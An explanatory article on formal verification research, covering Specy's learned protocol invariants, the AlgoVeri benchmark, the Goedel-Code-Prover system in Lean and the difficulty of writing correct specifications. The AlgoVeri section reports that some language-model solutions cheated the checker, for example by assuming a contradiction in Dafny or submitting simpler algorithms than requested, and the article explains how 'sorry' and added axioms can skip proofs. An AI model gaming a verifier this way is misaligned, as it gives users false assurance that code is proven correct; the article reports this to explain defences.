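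He and colleagues tested whether Specy could learn these invariants for six protocols that PVerifier, a deductive verifier for P, had already proved with invariants written by hand. The proofs used 28 invariants. Twelve concern only messages, and Specy learned all of them without help. The other 16 refer to the internal state of machines, and Specy learned them after the user added code to expose that state. Five of the six protocols needed such code.

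| Protocol | Message invariants | State invariants | Learning time (s) | Proof time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring leader election | 1 | 2 | 352 | 1.18 |
| Consensus | 1 | 5 | 925 | 0.14 |
| Distributed lock | 4 | 4 | 902 | 0.14 |
| Lock server | 4 | 4 | 620 | 0.11 |
| Firewall | 1 | 0 | 753 | 0.10 |
| Sharded key-value store | 1 | 1 | 481 | 0.85 |

The proof times are for PVerifier with every learned formula as input, after a person had translated the formulas into its syntax. Unnecessary formulas slow PVerifier down. The ring election proof took 1.18 seconds with all the learned formulas and 0.15 seconds with only the necessary invariants.

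DuoAI and SWISS, two leading tools for finding the invariants of distributed protocols, find and prove invariants much faster than Specy. According to He and colleagues, DuoAI finds proofs for these protocols within 8 seconds and SWISS within 20. Specy spends 6 to 15 minutes on learning alone and then depends on PVerifier for the proof. DuoAI and SWISS both propose invariants from a grammar and use the verifier Ivy to reject bad ones, so their result is a verified proof.

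However, DuoAI and SWISS need to be given the safety property to be proved, which Specy tries to discover, and a model in a decidable logic, where an algorithm can always determine whether a formula is true. Such a logic restricts how a model can use quantifiers, functions and arithmetic, and rewriting a protocol to fit these restrictions takes considerable expertise. Specy needs only traces, which can come from an ordinary executable model or a running system.

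The case for learning from traces is strongest for complex protocols. The faster tools, DuoAI and SWISS, have no reported results for Raft or for Vertical Paxos, a protocol that keeps machines in agreement while the set of machines changes. Specy learned the target properties of both, but PVerifier had not verified either protocol, so the learned rules are supported only by testing. Further tests falsified 10 of the 58 formulas for Raft and 5 of the 76 for Vertical Paxos, but none of the target properties. Specy therefore provides plausible rules to test and monitor for these protocols, but a team that needs a proof must get it another way. Basilisk, a 2025 tool, handles protocols outside decidable logics, but the user must write the proof that the invariants are inductive.

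### What Specy found at AWS

A specification can be useful before anyone proves it. One AWS protocol, MVCC-2PC, coordinates transactions across several database servers: the servers first prepare a transaction and then commit it. Specy learned three rules that the developers' specification lacked:

- only the leading server may start the commit;
- each server prepares a transaction at most once;
- the other servers' record of a transaction's status agrees with the leading server's.

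Members of the team confirmed that the protocol needs all three missed specifications. A system that broke them could commit transactions that the servers had not agreed on. The slides for the talk, also by He and colleagues, report two missed specifications instead of three.

In the same protocol, Specy learned that every commit message carries the status "OK". This rule held in the traces only because no server had failed to commit during the tests. The developers then added such failures to their tests. Someone who knows the system can thus use a rule that is stricter than intended to find what the tests leave out.

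In the second case study, He and colleagues used 114 traces from a leader election service in production, covering one hour on 109 machines in three data centres. Specy translated five rules learned from the P model into monitors, programs that watch the messages and raise an alarm when a rule fails. The monitors checked 11,045 events and found violations of one rule, which required every message in which a leader gives up its role to carry the same generation number, a counter attached to the leadership. The rule held in the model but was too strict for the real service, and the violations were not bugs. When Specy learned directly from the production traces, it found a looser rule, that the generation numbers move in only one direction.

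The developers still learned from the alarm that production behaved in ways their model tests had not covered. But a monitor cannot distinguish a faulty system from a faulty rule, so an engineer has to investigate each alarm from an unproved rule.

### Ranking the rules that remain

The evaluation measured whether Specy's output included the known specifications. A developer working on a new system has no such list and has to read the output to find the important rules. Even for the ring election, whose model is 47 lines long, Specy leaves 30 formulas, three of which state what the protocol is for. For MVCC-2PC, it leaves 89. Many of the others may be true but useless, because they describe incidental details of the messages. Z3 can establish that one formula follows from another, but it can't determine which formulas matter.

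*Ranking Formal Specifications using LLMs* (He, Ang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper Gupta co-wrote, uses a language model to rank learned specifications. It proposes four metrics that together rate how much a specification contributes to the correctness of the whole system, and the model applies its general reasoning ability to rank the candidates. He and colleagues tried the method on formulas learned for 11 open-source and 3 proprietary distributed systems, and report that it was effective at ranking the critical ones. Specy does not include the method, but they list ranking among their plans for it.

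No checker can test the model's ranking. If the ranking is wrong, a rule like the three that the MVCC-2PC team had missed could end up at the bottom of the list, where nobody would read it.

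## Training language models to write proofs that a checker accepts

A checker can test a proof that a language model writes, but not a ranking of specifications. In 2026 Gupta and her collaborators published a small model trained to write such proofs and a benchmark of how well general-purpose models write them.

For the benchmark, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ALGOVERI*, took 77 textbook algorithms and data structure operations, such as sorting, red-black trees and maximum flow, and wrote a specification for each in three verification languages. Earlier benchmarks gave each language different problems, so a high score in one might only mean that its problems were easier. In AlgoVeri, the preconditions and postconditions have the same meaning in all three:

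- Dafny is a language designed for verification. The author adds invariants and hints to the program, and an SMT solver tries to do the rest.
- Verus takes the same approach to programs in Rust, a language for low-level software, with fixed-width integers and strict rules about memory.
- Lean is a proof assistant. The author builds the proof from commands called tactics, and a small program, the kernel, checks every step.

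One task is to search a sorted array for the first position whose element is at least as large as a target. The Dafny solution printed in the paper is a short loop with three invariants and one hint. The Verus solution also has to convert machine indices into mathematical integers for use in its proof. The Lean solution replaces the loop with a recursive function that takes the invariant as an argument and proves at each call that it still holds.

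### How general models did

Each model received a description of the algorithm and its specification, and had to write both the program and the proof. If the checker rejected the result, the model received the error messages and could try again.

| Model | Attempts | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 1, with 15 repair rounds | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1, with 8 repair rounds | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
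| GPT-OSS-120B | 10, with 15 repair rounds each | 28.6% | 10.4% | 14.3% |

Zhao and colleagues highlight Gemini's figures, but no model was best in all three languages. The scores describe models available in early 2026.

A solution counted only if a second language model also judged that it implemented the requested algorithm. Without this filter, Gemini's score in Dafny would have been 55.8%, and GPT-5.3 Codex's score in Lean would have doubled to 23.4%. Some rejected solutions cheated, for example by having Dafny assume a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Others were correct but simpler than requested, such as a Union-Find structure without the path compression that makes it fast, which the checker accepted because the specification did not mention speed.

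The errors differed by language. In Dafny, Gemini fixed its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and could then work on the logic. In Verus, such errors persisted through all 15 rounds, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the combined rules of Rust and Verus and to a shortage of Verus code in the training data. In Lean, the model often cited nonexistent lemmas, and it misapplied real ones. The shared specifications may also have put Lean at a disadvantage, because they are not always written as a Lean user would write them.

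Error messages helped some models more than others. Gemini's pass rate in Dafny nearly tripled over the repair rounds, while GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three rounds. For the same number of generated answers, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well, and sometimes better, when it started each answer afresh instead of repairing its last one. On the hardest graph problems, success was close to zero in every language, so a more automated checker was not enough to solve them.

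Lean has two advantages that weigh against concentrating on Dafny, even if these results favor it. Lean's kernel is small enough to audit closely, whereas a Dafny proof is only as reliable as a large SMT solver, and researchers have found serious bugs in such solvers. Lean also shows what remains to be proved after each step, while a failed solver check often gives a model only a counterexample or a timeout.

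### Splitting a goal into lemmas

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, chose Lean for these reasons. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to prove that finished programs meet their specifications. For a program C with precondition P and postcondition Q, the goal is

for all x, P(x) implies Q(x, C(x)).

In Li and colleagues' running example, the input is a list in which one number occurs once and every other number occurs twice. The program scans the list and returns the first number that occurs once, using its own helper function, filterlist, to count. A reader can see that this works, but filterlist exists only in this program, so no Lean library contains a lemma about it. They argue that this makes proofs about programs harder for language models than proofs in mathematics, which draw on shared concepts. Training data also contains many explanations of mathematical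 proofs but almost none of why a program meets its specification.

The system's proof runs to more than 130 lines and uses six lemmas:

1. The helper function counts correctly.
2. The precondition guarantees that some number occurs once.
3. If the part of the list still to scan contains such a number, the scan returns one.
4. The program's result therefore occurs once.
5. Two different numbers cannot both occur once.
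6. Every number other than the result therefore occurs twice.

To find such lemmas, the model states them without proof and writes a proof of the goal that uses them. Lean checks that the goal follows from the lemmas. The model could pass this check with a false lemma such as "this list is empty and its length is greater than 0", which implies any goal. A tool called quickcheck therefore tests each lemma on up to 1,000 random inputs. If it finds a counterexample, the system discards the whole split.

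The system then splits the largest remaining goal in the same way. It stops after 128 rounds, or earlier if another split would leave more than 32 lemmas open. The model next tries to prove each remaining lemma, using Lean's error messages to revise its proof up to 128 times. A false lemma can pass the random tests, but the model will then fail to prove it, so the result is a wasted run.

### The decomposition score

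A split is useful only if the lemmas are easier than the goal. Li and colleagues estimate the difficulty of a statement G by its size d(G), the number of logical and program operators in it, such as "for all", "and", "=" and calls to filterlist. They combine the sizes of the lemmas L₁ to Lₖ into one number:

D = T · log(exp(d(L₁)/T) + … + exp(d(Lₖ)/T)).

The constant T controls how smoothly the formula combines the sizes. The score is

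S = max(1 − D/d(G), 0)

if Lean accepts the proof from the lemmas and quickcheck finds no counterexample, and S = 0 otherwise.

In the paper's illustration, a goal of size 18 splits into lemmas of sizes 7 and 8. With T = 1, D = log(e⁷ + e⁸) ≈ 8.31, so S ≈ 1 − 8.31/18 ≈ 0.54. D is close to the size of the largest lemma, which makes sense because a single lemma that the model cannot prove makes the whole proof fail. Adding the sizes instead would give 15 and a score of 0.17, which would discourage splitting a goal into many easy parts. Extra lemmas still lower the score, and ten lemmas of size 8 would score about 0.43. A lemma that restates the goal makes the score zero.

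The same score is the training reward and ranks candidate splits during the search, so the model learns to produce splits that rank highly. The score can also be computed before anyone has proved the lemmas. If the reward depended on a complete proof, most attempts would get no reward and the model would have little to learn from.

Size is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a short statement can be very hard to prove. Even so, on Verina, one of the test collections, an unscaled version of the score correctly ranked a random pair of problems, one that the system proved and one that it did not, about 90% of the time. Li and colleagues also applied the size comparison to splits that people had written for theorems in Lean's libraries. The result was positive for 9 of 14 theorems about program correctness and for none of 18 others, including ten from pure mathematics. The score is therefore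 specific to programs, and even there, using it would have meant rejecting five splits that human experts found useful.

### Training the prover

The training data came from about 5,000 programming problems, which GPT-5.2 translated into Lean. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash then produced 281,000 examples of splits and 151,000 of lemma proofs. Li and colleagues kept a split only if its score was positive, and a proof only if the kernel accepted it. They fine-tuned Qwen-3-8B, an open model, on the examples.

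Li and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model to propose splits, with S as the reward. For lemma proofs, they continued to train it to imitate successful examples, using its own proofs where it had found them and a larger model's where it had not. They kept the two kinds of training separate because a proof either passes or fails, and the more informative reward for splits would otherwise have dominated. They also added lemmas from the model's splits to the training problems, which gave it a growing supply of easier goals to practise on.

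Reinforcement learning raised the success rate on Verina only from 66.1% to 68.8%, and this difference could be due to chance because it comes from a single training run.

### What the prover solved

Li and colleagues tested the system on AlgoVeri and two collections of easier problems, Verina and Clever.

| Collection | Tasks | Proved | Disproved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verina | 189 | 68.8% | 23 |
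| Clever | 161 | 54.0% | 10 |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 62.3% | 14 |
| All | 427 | 62.0% | 47 |

The new prover proved 2.6 times as many tasks as BFS-Prover-V2, the best of the other systems tested, which proved 23.8%. When *VERINA* (Ye, 2026) introduced that collection, the best model, OpenAI's o3, proved 4.9% of its tasks with one attempt at each. For each disproved task, quickcheck found an input for which the program violates its specification, so no proof exists. The system proved about 70% of the 380 other tasks.

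The systems in the comparison used different amounts of computation. The other systems had 128 attempts at each task, and most of them had to write a whole proof at once without feedback. The new prover searched for up to 30 minutes per problem. Its result on Verina comes from 32 parallel runs, and a single run proved 29.1%. More attempts alone would probably not have closed the gap, because two of the other provers stopped improving well before 1,024 attempts.

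Much of the advantage came from the search, which also works with other models. Gemini-3-Flash proved 19.6% of Verina when it wrote whole proofs. This rose to 54.4% when GPT-5.2-Pro split the goals and Gemini proved the lemmas. The open model GPT-OSS-120B went from 20.1% to 44.9% when it did both jobs. Replacing both GPT-5.2-Pro and Gemini with the trained model added another 14 points to their 54.4%.

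"Strongest baseline" also means the strongest that Li and colleagues tested. Their comparison did not include Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic. Harmonic had announced a 96.8% success rate for Aristotle on Verina in 2025, according to the title of a post that Zhao and colleagues cite.

The new prover's 62.3% on AlgoVeri can't be compared directly with Gemini's 7.8% in Lean, because the tasks were different. Gemini had to write both the program and the proof, while the new prover received a finished program that GPT-5.2 had written and the researchers had checked by hand. Writing both makes it possible to choose a program that is easy to verify, but either step can fail.

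The successful proofs averaged 14 lemmas and 154 lines, and the longest had 680. Each covered a single procedure. Li and colleagues leave proofs that span several procedures to future work, although the boundaries between procedures were a central concern of Gupta's 2015 project.

Other researchers test language models on code from real software projects. Zhao and colleagues describe one such benchmark, VeruSAGE, in which AI agents use Verus to verify Rust projects. It emphasises the correctness of the whole system, whereas AlgoVeri focuses on whether a single algorithm computes the right answer.

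### Why an unreliable model can give reliable proofs

The trained prover makes many mistakes. Depending on the collection, Lean rejected 45% to 59% of its attempted splits because the proof from the lemmas failed. In 32% to 46% of runs, quickcheck refuted at least one lemma. These mistakes don't make the accepted proofs less trustworthy, because Lean's kernel checks each one in full.

FreqHorn's learner only proposes formulas, and separate code builds the questions for the solver. A language model, however, writes text that the checker reads as instructions, and both Dafny and Lean have instructions for skipping a proof. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and an author can add any statement as an axiom. The cheating in AlgoVeri exploited such features, so whoever runs the checker has to forbid them. Li and colleagues accept only Lean's three standard axioms and reject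 proofs that rely on the results of compiled code, because Lean's kernel doesn't check those results.

### Whether the specification says what was meant

The kernel also cannot check whether the theorem is the right one to prove. A specification for sorting might require only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same elements as the input.

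Random testing can detect some mismatches between a program and its specification. It found 23 in Verina, which supplies both, and 24 in the other two collections, for which GPT-5.2 wrote programs that people checked. It cannot detect a specification that is too weak, because the program still satisfies it. For AlgoVeri, experts wrote and reviewed the specifications. On some of the hardest tasks, they also confirmed that removing any clause would allow unwanted behaviour. Zhao and colleagues preferred this to relying on tests because Harmonic had reported errors in 10% of Verina's specifications, although they had passed tests.

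Min and colleagues argue that no sound automatic method can compare a formal statement with the informal text it came from. Even people make many errors in this translation; researchers corrected 118 of the 371 formalised mathematics problems in ProofNet. A tool can instead compare a model's translation with a trusted formal version, but this requires a definition of "equivalent". Lean's built-in definition is too strict. It treats m + 0 as equal to m, but not 0 + m, because it computes addition by recursion on the second number. Accepting any proof of equivalence is too loose, because all true theorems are then equivalent, including "1 + 1 = 2" and Fermat's Last Theorem. A compromise called BEq+ permits only simple calculation steps. It recognises 48.3% of equivalent pairs, and 98.0% of the matches it reports are correct.

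An error in a definition affects every theorem that uses it, which is a large part of Min and colleagues' case for formalising whole theories. They wrote that no existing method attempted the lowest layers of a theory, its basic definitions and axioms. The field has moved quickly, and *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (October 2026) describes systems that formalise hundreds of pages of textbooks on their own. But it cites a case study by Ilin and Nugent in which only 1 of 62 definitions was both correct and reusable. Software specifications have the same weakness. A proof about sorting, for example, depends on the definitions of "in order" and "same elements".

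In hardware, Min and colleagues consider writing the specification the main bottleneck, because mature tools usually handle the proof. Engineers write the properties in a language called SystemVerilog Assertions (SVA), working from documents that mix text and diagrams. In one example, the text says that control information "remains stable", and only the timing diagram shows that this applies from the next clock cycle. A model given only the text could easily write the wrong property.

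*SVAEval* (2026), by Gupta and Malik with Shih and Cho, presents a framework for testing language models that generate SVA properties. *AI for Verifiable Coding* (2026), the programme of a NeurIPS workshop on 13 December, lists one paper by Gupta, a possibly related one written with Fan, Cho and Malik. This is probably the paper for which Gupta lists a runner-up award for best paper at the workshop.

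A proof alone is weak evidence that a generated property is useful. As *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) points out, a property can be provable because it is weak or vacuous. For example, "every request receives an answer within three cycles" is true of a design that never receives a request. Mutation testing looks for this problem by planting bugs in a correct design and checking whether the property then fails. A property that holds in every faulty version catches none of those bugs. The method requires a design known to be correct, which an engineer verifying a new chip does not yet have.
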